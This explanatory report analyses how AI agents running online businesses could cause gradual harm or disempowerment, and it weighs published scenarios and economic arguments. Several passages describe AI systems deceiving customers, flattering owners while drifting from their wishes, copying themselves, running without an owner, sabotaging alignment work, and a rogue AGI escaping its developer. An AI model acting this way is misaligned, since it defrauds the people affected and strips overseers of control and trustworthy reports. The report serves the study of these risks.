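# Gradual harm from AI agents running online businesses for profit

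## The claim and the conditions it depends on

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that some users have begun setting AI systems to earn money online by trading or freelancing. Gradual harm from such systems is a threat model, meaning a described path from present conditions to a bad outcome. On this path, AI systems sell, market, freelance and trade much as people do, and their combined activity leaves the world worse off without any identifiable moment of AI takeover.

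*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the related argument that people could lose their influence over society in small steps, as AI replaces them in the roles that gave them influence. The argument covers government, art and companionship as well as work. The claim about online businesses is narrower, and parts of it are easier to check, because a business's accounts show whether it has money left at the end of the month.

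### How an agent would run an online business

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, email, code and payment accounts. Software agents have existed for a long time, but *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) explains that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can now interpret an instruction in ordinary words and carry it out. An AI-run business is one in which an AI agent makes the day-to-day decisions, regardless of who owns the business and receives the profit.

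Suppose an owner tells an agent to earn money from printable household planners. The agent reads forums and search data and finds that parents of children with food allergies keep asking for a weekly meal chart. It designs one, sets a price of, say, $6 and writes a listing. It reaches customers through a marketplace's search results, paid advertisements or messages to strangers, and takes payment through the marketplace or a payment processor. Delivering a file is trivial, but physical goods are harder because the agent must order from a supplier and deal with late parcels. Any profit goes to the owner or into more advertising and a second product, for which the agent repeats the process.

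Payment used to be an obvious obstacle. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* quotes a description of agents' inability to hold and spend money as a "huge limiting factor", and lists efforts by Stripe, Visa, Mastercard, Coinbase and others to remove it. Of the other steps, designing and delivering a file depend mostly on the agent's own skill, while finding a need and reaching buyers depend on other people, who are free to ignore the agent.

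The difference between a business that uses AI and one that AI runs is partly a matter of degree. *AI is the Strategy* (2025) describes Swan AI, a start-up that supplies other firms with sales leads. Agents do most of the work, finding and qualifying prospects with almost no human direction, but people still run the firm. They develop the system, check that its messages stay within the rules and handle business development.

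### Three versions of the claim

In the owned version, a person owns the business and collects the profit. The agent makes the decisions, and the owner may know little about how it earns the money. Harm can come from the trade itself, or from what a few owners do once they are very rich.

In the ownerless version, the agent pays its own computing and operating costs out of what it earns, and nobody is minding it. An agent that funds itself can still have an owner, because somebody may hold the passwords and take the surplus. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent that can cover its own costs may keep running after its operator loses interest or disappears, and Kulveit and colleagues mention in passing that some AI systems may "effectively own themselves".

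In the volume version, thousands of ordinary AI-run businesses do harm together, though none does much alone. The harm is what economists call a negative externality, a cost that falls on people who are not party to a transaction. If ten thousand small shops each post a hundred false reviews, each shop is responsible for only one ten-thousandth of the harm, but shoppers face a million false reviews and honest sellers can no longer use reviews to earn trust.

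All three differ from a sudden takeover, in which an AI system aims at control and seizes it at a particular moment, by force or deceit. Some people in the field still fear such a takeover. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees a reasonable chance of a mass-casualty disaster or an overthrown government within six months. The magazine calls the six-month prospect of an overthrown government an outlier even among people who worry about such things. It also quotes Ajeya Cotra of the research nonprofit METR, who expects that AI systems emerging from a rapid cycle of self-improvement could easily overpower humanity in a conflict. A business agent may also deceive, but it does so to make a sale. Kulveit and colleagues hold that people could lose their influence "without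 any coordinated power-seeking" by AI systems, and the business claim shares that premise.

### Five conditions

The earning condition is that agents bring in more money than they cost to run. Qu and colleagues put the break-even point for a self-funding agent into a formula:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{inf}} + C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{tx}} + C_{\text{retry}}$$

The left side is the revenue the agent can expect over some period, such as a week. The right side adds up the inference cost (the price of the computing an AI model uses while it works), outside tools, rented servers and storage, transaction fees, and the waste from failed attempts. The formula leaves out a shop's other costs, above all advertising. If the planner shop takes in $400 a month and spends $150 on the items in the formula and $300 on advertising, it satisfies the formula but loses $50.

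Under the divergence condition, what earns an agent money differs, at important points, from what is good for people. The planner sells better if its listing falsely claims that doctors approved it. Human sellers learned this long ago, and Kulveit and colleagues build on it, arguing that where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may follow the reward more effectively than people did. The condition therefore requires neither malice nor a new kind of misconduct. It does require the false claim to remain profitable after refunds, complaints and lost repeat custom, which is less obvious.

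Effects must also build up, whether as wealth, influence or damage, instead of being competed away (the accumulation condition). If the allergy chart earns well for a month, but forty rivals then copy it and the price falls to almost nothing, little wealth builds up. A shop that uses each month's profit to build a mailing list that rivals cannot copy gains a lasting advantage. Damage can build up without any profit, because false reviews may stay online long after the shop that posted them has closed.

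The non-correction condition is that owners, customers, platforms, courts and governments do not stop or reverse the process in time. It fails if a marketplace closes an AI-run shop on the first day of complaints and the shop stays closed. It seems more likely to hold if the operator reopens the shop under a new name that evening, and if the marketplace takes a fee on every sale, which gives it a reason to ignore complaints.

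The last condition is severity: the total harm must become very large and hard to reverse before some faster change overtakes it. A web full of poor planners and false reviews is a nuisance, far short of the catastrophe Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way, and perhaps cannot secure the basics of life. If the people Mother Jones quotes are right about the next year or so, a faster change would overtake the slow build-up of commercial harm when it had hardly started.

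A pathway that needs all five conditions can't be more likely than the least likely of them. If each had, for illustration, a 70% chance given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would have about a 17% chance. These chances are conditional because one condition can make another more likely. Kulveit and colleagues stress that economic power buys influence over policy, which brings more economic power. In this report's terms, accumulation makes correction less likely, so treating the two as independent would understate the risk.

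The three versions also lean on the conditions in different ways.

| Condition | Owned version | Ownerless version | Volume version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earning | Needed, with profits large enough to matter | Needed strictly, since nobody covers a loss | Needed only loosely: people must keep starting such businesses, even if many lose money |
| Divergence | Needed, in the trade or in how owners use their wealth | Needed in the trade or in how the agent spends | Needed, mostly as externalities |
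| Accumulation | Of wealth or influence | Of wealth, at least a reserve for bad months | Of damage only |
| Non-correction | Outsiders fail to restrain an owner who gains from the business | Hosts and payment firms fail to cut the agent off | Closing single businesses does not bring down the total |
| Severity | Needed | Needed | Needed |

Proof that agents will never grow rich would thus greatly weaken the owned and ownerless versions but barely affect the volume version. Qu and colleagues relay a report of an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is roughly ten cents a post before costs, which they do not give. Earnings that small won't make an agent rich, but the posts are still online. The volume version's weak point is severity. It is much easier to see how a flood of small businesses makes the internet worse than how it leaves people permanently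 without influence.

The ownerless version is in some respects the most fragile, though it sounds the most alarming. An agent without a sponsor has to meet the earning condition through every bad month. According to Qu and colleagues, an agent that merely funds itself still depends on a particular host or account, so whoever shuts that down can disable the agent no matter how much money it holds.

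### What agents can do now, and why customers are a separate matter

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task that METR predicts the agent will complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Since May 2026 the page has carried a warning that figures above 16 hours are unreliable on METR's existing tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's update in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing a report by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

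Those figures are second-hand, and even if they are accurate, they do not mean that an agent can run a shop unattended for a week. A time horizon measures how hard a task is, and METR warns against reading it as how long an agent can be left alone. The tasks behind that page's figures come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR designed them to be self-contained, with a clear goal and automatic scoring.

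Selling differs from the tasks METR originally used. Witkin's critique of METR's measure, *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of how those tasks differed from real ones: they involved no interaction with other agents, few tight limits on resources, and few mistakes that carry a heavy penalty. An online shop has all three difficulties, since rivals respond to its prices, its advertising budget runs out, and one ban from a marketplace can put it out of business. Deciding what needs doing is the first step of the loop for a business, and Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that this is sometimes unclear in real workplaces.

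If an advertisement costs 50 cents a click and one visitor in twenty buys, each sale costs $10 in advertising. A $6 planner loses money at that rate, however well the agent designed it. Better technical skill makes the planner cheaper to produce, but it also lowers production costs for every rival with access to the same model.

Results from messier work point the same way. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations for its researchers, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This is about as close as a laboratory test comes to a business offering something no customer wants, though these customers were unusually expert. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October, agents working alone inside the company completed an estimated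 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses a stricter standard, 80% success, and finds that agents meet it only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam's own upward adjustment, and about nine minutes at Google. This gap may come partly, but probably not entirely, from how the tasks are timed, since METR times people who are new to a task, while the companies' staff know their own systems well.

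Agents may still learn to sell. The OpenAI figure stood at 23% in March, so it doubled in seven months. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers the same question in other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and reports similar exponential trends from different starting levels. Unlike most work that relies heavily on judgement, running a shop also produces a daily score in money. The score is noisy and doesn't measure harm to third parties, but a developer can use it to train an agent. For now, the safest conclusion is the one Qu and colleagues reached in April 2026, that there is limited evidence of agents supporting themselves over long periods in realistic conditions, and no comprehensive benchmark that counts revenue and running costs together.

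### What each kind of evidence can show

Only a trial with real money tests the earning condition directly, because real customers can decline to buy. Such trials have been few and short, and we can learn little from a few weeks of one shop's accounts about whether wealth builds up over years or what happens when ten thousand shops do the same thing. Simulated businesses can run for longer and in larger numbers, and researchers can repeat them with one instruction changed. They are therefore well suited to testing the divergence condition, which concerns whether an agent told to maximise profit will lie or collude. They are a weak test of the earning condition, because the designer decides how readily the simulated customers buy.

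Observing existing businesses is the best way to estimate volume and to learn whether platforms catch offenders. However, from outside, a shop run by an agent can look identical to one whose owner only uses a chatbot to write listings. Statutes and court rulings bear on non-correction because they show which legal restraints exist and whom a victim could sue, but they do not show whether anyone will enforce those restraints against a seller who vanishes and returns.

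There is little to observe yet on accumulation and severity, so the case rests on reasoning. Economic arguments can show what follows if agents are cheap, plentiful and easy to copy, and their conclusions are only as good as those assumptions. Published scenarios can show whether the steps fit together, but not how likely they are. Forecasts estimate likelihood and timing, but they are judgements about a process that nobody has seen run to its end. They deserve most weight when the forecaster states which of the five conditions they mainly depend on.

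## Scenarios in which ordinary business leads to lasting harm

Much of the writing about slow harm from AI goes back to Paul Christiano's essay *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). Its first part describes the gap between what people want and what anyone can measure. Residents want safe streets, for instance, but a police force counts reported crimes. An AI system that learns by trial and error can lower that count just as well by discouraging victims from reporting crimes as by preventing them.

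In the first part of his essay, Christiano describes a future in which companies use AI to increase profits. Profit roughly measures whether a company gives customers something they value, and at first better AI raises profits mainly through better products. Later, more of the gain comes from manipulating customers, capturing regulators and even theft. Shareholders grow richer on paper, but when they try to use the money, they rely on AI advisers that have become very good at making them feel they are succeeding. No AI system seizes power in this scenario, though some do in the essay's second part.

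The shop that sells household planners could change in the same way on a small scale. A weak agent raises sales by tidying up the allergy chart. A stronger agent with the same instructions tests a thousand listings and finds that frightening parents sells more planners than any improvement to the chart. If Christiano is right, the divergence condition becomes easier to satisfy as agents improve, unless the people checking them improve at a similar rate.

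Kulveit and colleagues cite the essay and extend its argument to society as a whole. Other writers start from a particular kind of business and disagree about who would own the agents and whether the owners would also be harmed.

### One owner for every business

A scenario from 2025 describes a "capitalist agent" that runs an entire company for a single owner. It writes to prospects, builds software from customer feedback, files the paperwork and talks to investors on video calls using a generated face. It can create as many sales representatives as it needs, in any language. Its only measure of success is the owner's bank balance. Business partners who realise they are dealing with software keep quiet because the deals make them money too, and governments don't intervene because they collect the tax. Once the ordinary business has done well, the agent moves into investing.

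Then an insider leaks the software. Anyone can now start such a company by passing a bank's identity check, paying in some capital and typing in an idea. Firms with human managers can't compete, and the profit from each business goes to one person.

A commenter asked what these businesses would sell, to whom, and what the customers would pay with, and said the plan looked like automated pyramid schemes in which everyone sells each other nothing. The scenario's author replied that the agents would sell what businesses already sell, such as building supplies, software and investment services. They would have to earn real money in the same economy as everyone else, and customers would still decide what to buy. The commenter added that the agent could also supply the business idea, leaving the owner with nothing to do. The author agreed, but thought the agent would have no incentive to act on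 the idea because money is just another number to an AI system.

The reply covers what the businesses would sell but not how customers would pay for it. If agents replace the staff at most firms, many customers lose the wages they would have spent, and the reply's only answer is that this unemployment will be temporary. The point about incentives is also weak, since an owner can tell the agent to look for ideas and act on them.

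A few owners can build up wealth while only they have the software. The leak that ruins human-run firms also ends this advantage, because every rival then has the same software, and competition may leave very little profit for anyone.

The scenario is vague about the harm. Its author expects job losses and the ruin of well-off people who don't understand the technology, but describes the end state almost hopefully, as a balance of economic power, and wants people to build the software soon. A catastrophe appears only in the discussion afterwards, where the author imagines an owner who secretly uses an agent to build the world's most profitable company, buys control of a government with nuclear weapons and sets out to kill everyone. This meets the severity condition, but only because the owner intends mass murder, and the agent's ordinary trade contributes only the money.

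It is also unclear why governments would do nothing. They collect large sums in taxes from banks, airlines and tobacco companies, and they regulate all three. Tax revenue may make a government slower to act, but the scenario depends on it preventing action altogether.

### An open model that covers its own costs

*The Agentic Clusterfuck* (2026) begins with an open model, one that anybody can download and run. Someone gives it internet access and tools and tells it to make as much money as possible, and on average it earns a little more than its computing costs. According to the paper, this requires only a slight improvement on the best models available to the public, which are unreliable over long tasks and can't set their own goals.

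Suppose one copy of an AI agent costs $10 a day to run and brings in $11. Few investments pay as well, so people start thousands of copies. Copies that ignore the law may earn more, which leads to a wave of scams and ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). If competition then cuts daily revenue to $9.90 per copy, ordinary investors leave. A government that wants to disrupt a rival country may stay, because losing ten cents a day per copy is a very low price for a hacking campaign it can deny.

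Ownership matters less over time in this scenario. People start the agents, but an agent can copy itself to any computer capable of running it, so finding one owner or disabling one server achieves little. Groups of agents begin to coordinate and compete, and fully automated businesses might emerge and outcompete those run by people. If the agents' hacking and volume of activity become severe enough, the open internet may become unusable.

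The author gives about a 35% chance that "something vaguely like this" occurs in the next few years, perhaps as soon as a year from the time of writing. The author doesn't define the phrase, so a few thousand profitable spam agents might count, or perhaps only an unusable internet would. Those outcomes must have very different probabilities. The estimate shows that the author takes the scenario seriously, but the forecast is too vague to check afterwards.

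Commenters mostly doubted that the agents could keep earning. One argued that a self-funding agent would lose to agents owned by companies, which get computing and electricity more cheaply and already have business connections. A company could add another AI worker for less than the self-funding agent needs to keep running. The same commenter argued that turning to crime wouldn't help, because cartels and intelligence agencies have similar advantages of scale. Others expected profit margins to shrink quickly as the copies multiplied.

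Part of this objection does not apply to an agent that steals its computing power. Another commenter pointed to a laboratory demonstration of a computer worm, a program that spreads itself from machine to machine, that runs an open model on the machines it infects. The commenter predicted that a self-copying worm based on a language model would appear outside the laboratory by July 2027. This makes the ownerless version of the claim more plausible, but an agent running on stolen computers is a security problem whether or not it runs a shop.

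The version of the argument based on volume is more convincing. One commenter observed that honest AI-run businesses would not use up the opportunities for fraud. A thousand new shops can saturate the market for planners without making ransomware any less profitable. Another noted that if agents vary and the successful ones make more copies, the traits that spread best will become more common, whatever the original developers intended.

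The severity of the harm is harder to establish. If nobody trusted the internet, the agents would suffer too, since scams need victims who still answer messages from strangers. One commenter expected people to fall back on meeting in person before they trusted anyone. That would be a serious and expensive loss, but it would also help correct the problem by making scams harder to run.

### Firms that need nothing from people

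AI researcher Andrew Critch told the story of the Production Web in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). "Multipolar" means that many AI systems and organisations are involved and none is in charge. Shareholders own the firms in the story, and the firms' boards of directors still meet.

One scenario begins with software that advises managers and soon replaces most of them. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies work faster and negotiate better deals, and they increasingly trade with each other in materials, construction, property and utilities. Some can manufacture almost anything with robots. Within a few years, most of their human staff have left with generous pay-offs, and these companies can operate together without input from other companies.

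Goods are plentiful and very cheap at this stage, so ordinary people do well and the firms are hard to restrain. Critch points out that courts in competition cases ask whether consumers have been harmed, and these consumers are benefiting from low prices. The firms have also moved from banks to digital currencies, so regulators have few records to audit. Board members can no longer tell whether the firms serve people or merely keep them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the firms for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The firms gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

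In one of Critch's variations, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks keep up by automating themselves, and regulators demand regular reports on what the firms spend and how society benefits. But some countries relax their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries must relax theirs too or lose importance. People ask their governments to close the firms down, but by then doing so would take a civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them.

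The version closest to online business starts with software that searches the web for companies that could profit from dealing with each other, arranges the deals by email and keeps a share of the profit. Five such agents are running on day 30 and dozens on day 60. Some set up anonymous news sites and leak true information that pushes companies towards doing business with them. By day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company. One grows rich on the stock market and becomes very popular by building free houses. Within about two years, agents are covering the Earth's surface with factories. Almost nothing in this version is gradual, but it includes a step that a shop selling digital planners lacks, in which agents use their online profits to buy mines, robots and land.

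Critch's main point is that all the versions end the same way. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, no matter who is in front. Competitive pressure similarly keeps the economy on course, so correcting a single firm would not change the outcome. Critch credits the blogger Scott Alexander with a 2016 forerunner, the "ascended economy", in which a self-contained network of companies operates without people and gradually comes to disregard human values.

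Critch assumes that the businesses would make money and mostly explains why the harm would go uncorrected, which is the strongest part of the story. The competition between lax and strict countries resembles what already happens with corporate tax. The weak point is the destruction of water and air, because the shareholders who own the firms need both.

### Whether obedient firms would be enough

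Christiano pressed this point in a long exchange with Critch after the story appeared. An AI system is "aligned" with someone if it tries to do what that person wants. Christiano accepted that if every firm's AI manager were aligned with its shareholders, the firms would still automate fully, trade with each other and produce as efficiently as they could. He asked at what point a firm would use its resources against its own shareholders. If water ran short, an aligned manager should work as hard to secure it as it had worked to build factories. Competition may explain why firms produce and invest so much, but it doesn't determine how they finally use the proceeds.

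Critch argued that alignment comes in degrees. In his scenario, a company's board at first meets regularly with its AI manager and corrects its decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board asks for fewer. The manager warns that its decisions will drift from what the board wants, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board would prefer that all the others stop cutting back on meetings, but none can risk stopping alone.

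He also warned against treating a number very close to one as if it were one. If a manager does what its owners want in 9,999 decisions out of 10,000, the chance that it gets a million independent decisions all right is

$$0.9999^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 4 \times 10^{-44}$$

which is zero for any practical purpose. The arithmetic is correct, but it only matters if one bad decision can do permanent damage. Most mistakes in business, such as overpaying a supplier, leave the owner free to try again.

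Christiano responded that Critch had described a misaligned manager. To him, a system that keeps its owners satisfied from day to day while moving steadily away from what they want is a textbook example of what alignment research tries to prevent. He therefore thought the best remedy was to fix the individual systems. Critch wanted more work on how companies and countries could agree to slow down together.

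The underlying disagreement was about which organisations win when they compete. Critch held that organisations that aim only to acquire more resources tend to beat those that also care about, say, parents having good relationships with their children. Christiano replied that people with ordinary values can also save and invest to have more influence later. He argued that looking after people would cost such a small share of a rich economy that purely acquisitive firms would gain on everyone else extremely slowly. Critch suggested that others would copy the acquisitive firms' methods, or invest in those firms, until the methods had spread everywhere. Christiano asked why those methods would be better, and Critch did not give an example that satisfied him.

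Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, argued that governments could change course. If AI advisers are honest with the people they serve, the leaders of the major powers will learn in time that the present course is going to kill them. These leaders are few enough to make a bargain, and they could accept slower growth. Shulman thought the problem was more like avoiding nuclear war than like the slow politics of climate change. He made an exception for a world in which small firms or countries could match the great powers before anyone stopped them. Critch was less hopeful. He estimated a chance of 10% or more this century that rival cultures would give up control of their technology step by step until humanity died out, compared with about 3% at most for a takeover by a single power.

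Christiano has the stronger argument about shareholders, because Critch's story never shows an aligned manager choosing to ruin its owners. But aligned managers can still ruin their owners through their combined actions. Suppose ten firms draw water from the same underground source. Each can earn an extra $1 million by pumping harder, which does $3 million of damage, shared equally among the ten groups of shareholders. An aligned manager pumps harder because its own shareholders gain $1 million and bear only $300,000 of the damage. When all ten managers do this, every group gains $1 million and loses $3 million. Christiano agreed that an aligned system isn't automatically good at bargaining, so the outcome depends on whether the owners or their governments can make and enforce an agreement.

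The exchange also left out people who own no shares. A manager perfectly aligned with its shareholders has no reason to protect a stranger downstream, or a parent who buys a planner because of a false claim about doctors. In the volume version, most of the harm falls on people like these, and solving Christiano's problem would not help them much.

Christiano conceded that he expected many customers to be fairly happy with misaligned systems that please the board and pass the best available audits, so commercial incentives alone may not make the systems safe. His view and Critch's therefore lead to much the same prediction about what companies will buy.

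### From lost wages to lost influence

Kulveit and colleagues give a broader account, in which people, companies and governments may all own the AI systems. People influence an economy deliberately through what they choose to buy, and without trying because employers need workers and governments need taxpayers. As AI replaces human labour, people lose this unplanned influence first. Most people lose their wages, so their spending then has less effect on what companies produce. Managers also hand over more decisions to AI, since a firm that waits for human approval loses business to one that doesn't.

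The damage then spreads to culture and the state. Until now, no culture could survive for long if it stopped people from working and feeding themselves. An economy that runs without human workers removes this limit, and AI systems produce more and more of what people read and watch. A state that no longer needs its citizens' labour has less reason to look after them. It may work efficiently, perhaps more so than before, but elections and protests have less influence over it.

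Changes in employment, public opinion and regulation can reinforce each other. For example, AI-run shops and agencies might replace many of a country's sales assistants and copywriters. The firms could then spend money on lobbying and on AI-made media that present automation as inevitable. Voters who accept this would ask for less protection, the government would loosen its rules, and more firms would automate. All of this could happen without any agent deceiving its owner.

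Public reaction could also slow the harm. Copywriters who lose their jobs have a grievance and can still vote, and shoppers may start to prefer human sellers. Jedlička's main criticism of Kulveit and colleagues, in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that they include only feedback that increases the risk and leave out feedback that would reduce it. In their account, society moves towards catastrophe without serious opposition, which he argues fits badly with the history of technology. People may act early on what they expect to happen, as in his example of a bank run, where customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so cause the failure.

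This is a fair criticism of how smoothly the scenario unfolds, but it is a weaker objection to the ending, because resistance can fail. In Critch's version with stricter regulators, governments and ordinary people resist but fail because of competition between countries. Jedlička doesn't promise a happy outcome either. He expects a wider range of possible futures, including major social conflict set off by the mere expectation of advanced AI. If he is right, the scenario is less likely to unfold quietly to its end and more likely to be interrupted by a political crisis.

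### Who would still hold power

Tom Davidson makes the most damaging objection in his rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. When people stop earning wages, the income from production goes by default to the owners of capital, who are human and can have capable AI systems invest for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition among easily copied workers might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax whatever remained. A small group of people would end up with enormous wealth and everyone else might have very little power, but humanity as a whole would not have lost control.

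Davidson applies the same reasoning to culture and politics. If people have the money, they decide which AI-made films and companions succeed, and people harmed by such products will visibly do badly, so fewer others will imitate them. The few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers and strong reasons to cooperate, so it's hard to see concretely how they would all lose power. Davidson concludes that convincing versions of the scenario rely on either misaligned AI or power concentrated among a few humans. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than those alternatives.

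For AI-run businesses, this means the main danger comes from agents that do exactly as their owners tell them and pass the money to a few people, which is roughly the situation in the capitalist-agent scenario before the leak. Agents that have no owner and keep their own profits are a smaller concern.

Jan Kulveit, the paper's first author, replied that people can legally own something without controlling it. Britain's tax authority collects revenue in the King's name. Centuries ago the monarch had a large say in taxes and could spend the revenue, but the King now has almost no say in either. People might likewise own shares in automated companies but have little influence over what those companies do. Property also depends on a state to enforce it. Davidson objected that this is already true. One of Kulveit's co-authors answered that the stakes would be higher, because workers who lose their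 savings can still earn a living, but pensioners who lose their pensions may starve.

The reply on culture is stronger. Davidson assumes that people know what they want and spend accordingly, but culture largely shapes what they want. Kulveit gave the example of people in India and Pakistan with almost no money who run anonymous accounts that influence American political debate and even Elon Musk. Davidson answered that humans would own the AI systems that produce culture. They probably would, but ownership offers little protection if the owners compete for attention and the most manipulative material wins. The same co-author illustrated this with an imagined company that exists to produce clickbait for its shareholders.

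David Duvenaud, another co-author, draws a historical parallel in a podcast episode presented by Wilbin. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, yet it mostly missed out on the new source of wealth. The parallel supports the claim that particular owners can lose their position, but it doesn't show that people in general can, because the new industrialists were human too.

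Kulveit's royal example has a similar problem. A critic in the same discussion noted that English kings lost power through open conflict rather than gradually. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, James II lost his throne, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what had happened to earlier ones. If that precedent applies, owners of automated firms would notice that they were losing control and fight over it, which looks more like the sudden conflicts that gradual scenarios were supposed to replace.

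Davidson also tried to build the strongest version of the scenario himself, with about 20 leading AI companies in several competing blocs selling systems that don't seek power but are somewhat misaligned. The systems flatter their users and play down long-term risks. Firms that use them gain an advantage, and people adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing, such as that the distant future doesn't matter. More careful investors become a shrinking minority. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected but doubted it could last. Millions of capable AI systems would be working on alignment during those years. They would either solve most of the problem or turn out to be sabotaging the work, in which case the danger would be an ordinary takeover.

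Zvi Mowshowitz thinks alignment offers much less protection. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* treats the loss of human control as the baseline outcome even if every AI system faithfully serves its user, because people will voluntarily hand over more and more power. One of Kulveit's co-authors described a bargain that could produce this, in which an owner accepts a hundred years of wealth and influence in return for letting an AI system do as it pleases afterwards. Once some owners take the deal, others have to do the same or lose ground in the meantime. Davidson's truthful advisers would not prevent this, because the owners already know exactly what they are giving up. A binding agreement among the owners would prevent it, but the co-author thought one would be hard to reach because there is no obviously fair way to divide the gains from cooperating.

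## Economic arguments about whether AI agents could accumulate wealth

Most of the scenarios assume that agents or their owners grow rich. Economics gives some reason to doubt this, because a business that anyone can start and cheaply copy is usually a poor way to get rich.

### The profit of one agent and of 25,000

An agent's profit for a day is

$$\pi = R - (C + M + F + L)$$

where π is profit, R revenue, C inference cost, M marketing, F the fees of marketplaces and payment firms, and L losses from refunds, fraud and failed work. Suppose that an agent selling household planners takes in $50 a day. It spends $15 on inference, $18 on advertising and $4 on fees, and loses $3 to refunds, which leaves a profit of $10. These numbers are invented.

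Suppose also that agents spend all their profit on running more copies. The $50 an agent earns today then pays for 1.25 agents tomorrow at $40 each, so the number of agents grows by 25% a day. One agent becomes about nine after ten days and about 800 after thirty.

Customers have only so much to spend, however. If they spend $1 million a day on everything these agents sell, there is enough business for 20,000 agents to take in $50 each. With 25,000 agents, average revenue falls to $40, which only covers costs, and there is no profit left to buy more copies. Starting from a single agent, and if the margin held until then, the number would reach 25,000 after

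$$\frac{\ln 25{,}000}{\ln 1.25} \approx 45 \text{ days}$$

Real sellers would start undercutting each other before the market was full, so growth would probably slow earlier. The market would then take longer to fill, but its size would still set the limit on the number of agents, and copying speed would matter much less. If the number of agents grew by only 5% a day, it would reach the same 25,000 in about 208 days. A market ten times as large would support 250,000 agents, and at the original pace they would need only ten more days to fill it.

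A single owner who controlled this market would stop at 20,000 agents and collect $200,000 a day, or about $73 million a year. But if outsiders can see that each agent makes $10 a day and can start their own, which economists call free entry, they will keep adding agents until that profit is gone. Getting rich depends on keeping competitors out, and an agent's ability to copy itself doesn't help with that.

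If sellers make no profit and have the costs above, $375,000 a day of the customers' $1 million goes to companies that sell computing, $450,000 to advertising companies and $100,000 to marketplaces and payment firms. If those companies have few rivals, they can grow rich even though the sellers make no profit. They could also raise their prices. A commenter on *The Agentic Clusterfuck* noted that the best public models are expensive to run, and another wondered whether thousands of miniature AI companies could compete for computing with the AI developers, who are short of it themselves.

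Free entry does much less to limit externalities. If each of the 25,000 agents sends 200 unwanted messages a day, strangers receive five million messages and spend about 2,800 hours a day deleting them, at two seconds each. The agents send these messages whether they make a profit or break even. If better technology then halves an agent's total costs to $20 a day, the same market supports 50,000 agents sending ten million messages a day, still at zero profit. Lower costs therefore increase the harm from message volume without making any agent rich.

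One commenter on the same scenario suggested that someone could privately build a system that took all the easy ways of making money online, leaving rogue agents with no income to sustain themselves. The arithmetic supports this use of competition in any market that honest sellers are willing to enter, but that excludes fraud.

### Large firms with cheaper computing

Even when agents make zero profit on average, an agent with lower costs than its rivals can still make money. The earlier objection that a self-funding agent would lose to company-owned ones is based on this difference in costs. Suppose a large company can run the planner agent for $30 a day while a lone agent pays $40. The company adds agents until average revenue per agent falls just below $40 a day. It then earns almost $10 a day on each of its own agents, while the lone agent slowly runs out of money. If a second company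 with the same low costs enters, revenue falls towards $30. The lone agent then loses about $10 a day, so a reserve of $1,000 lasts about 100 days.

This seems right for a market that large companies want to enter. They may not bother with one worth $500 a day, which would support about a dozen agents at $40 each, but none of those agents would get rich. A lone agent may also save money by ignoring tax and consumer law. If it saves more than $10 a day this way, it can undercut the company and has a reason to keep breaking the law for as long as it trades.

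The objection is therefore stronger against the claim that AI agents could accumulate wealth than against the claim that they could earn money. Some self-funding agents might survive in small or illegal markets, but ordinary trade is unlikely to make them wealthy while companies with lower costs can offer the same products or services.

### What a rogue system could sell

A lone agent might escape this position if it had something that large firms wanted to buy. In *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, Xu and Shulman (2021) argue that a sufficiently advanced system would, because it could sell itself. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means an AI system that can do more or less anything a person can do, and a rogue AGI is one that acts outside its developer's control.

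In one example, a company called Alpha spends $1 trillion to create an AGI called Alice, and a copy of Alice escapes onto the internet. The escaped copy avoids the alignment tax, the extra cost of keeping an AI system to its owner's wishes. That advantage alone looks too small for the copy to catch up with Alpha, which starts with between 100 and a million times the copy's resources.

Xu and Shulman compare Alice to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million, one ten-thousandth of the fund's money. They say that even if the employee's money grew at twice the fund's yearly rate, catching up would take 13 years. That figure is correct only if the employee's wealth doubles every year relative to the fund's. A commenter called Hoagy calculated that catching up would take 189 years if the fund earned 5% a year and the employee 10%, though the exact answer is closer to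 198. Hoagy added that money moves much faster when investors transfer it, citing the growth of the asset manager BlackRock.

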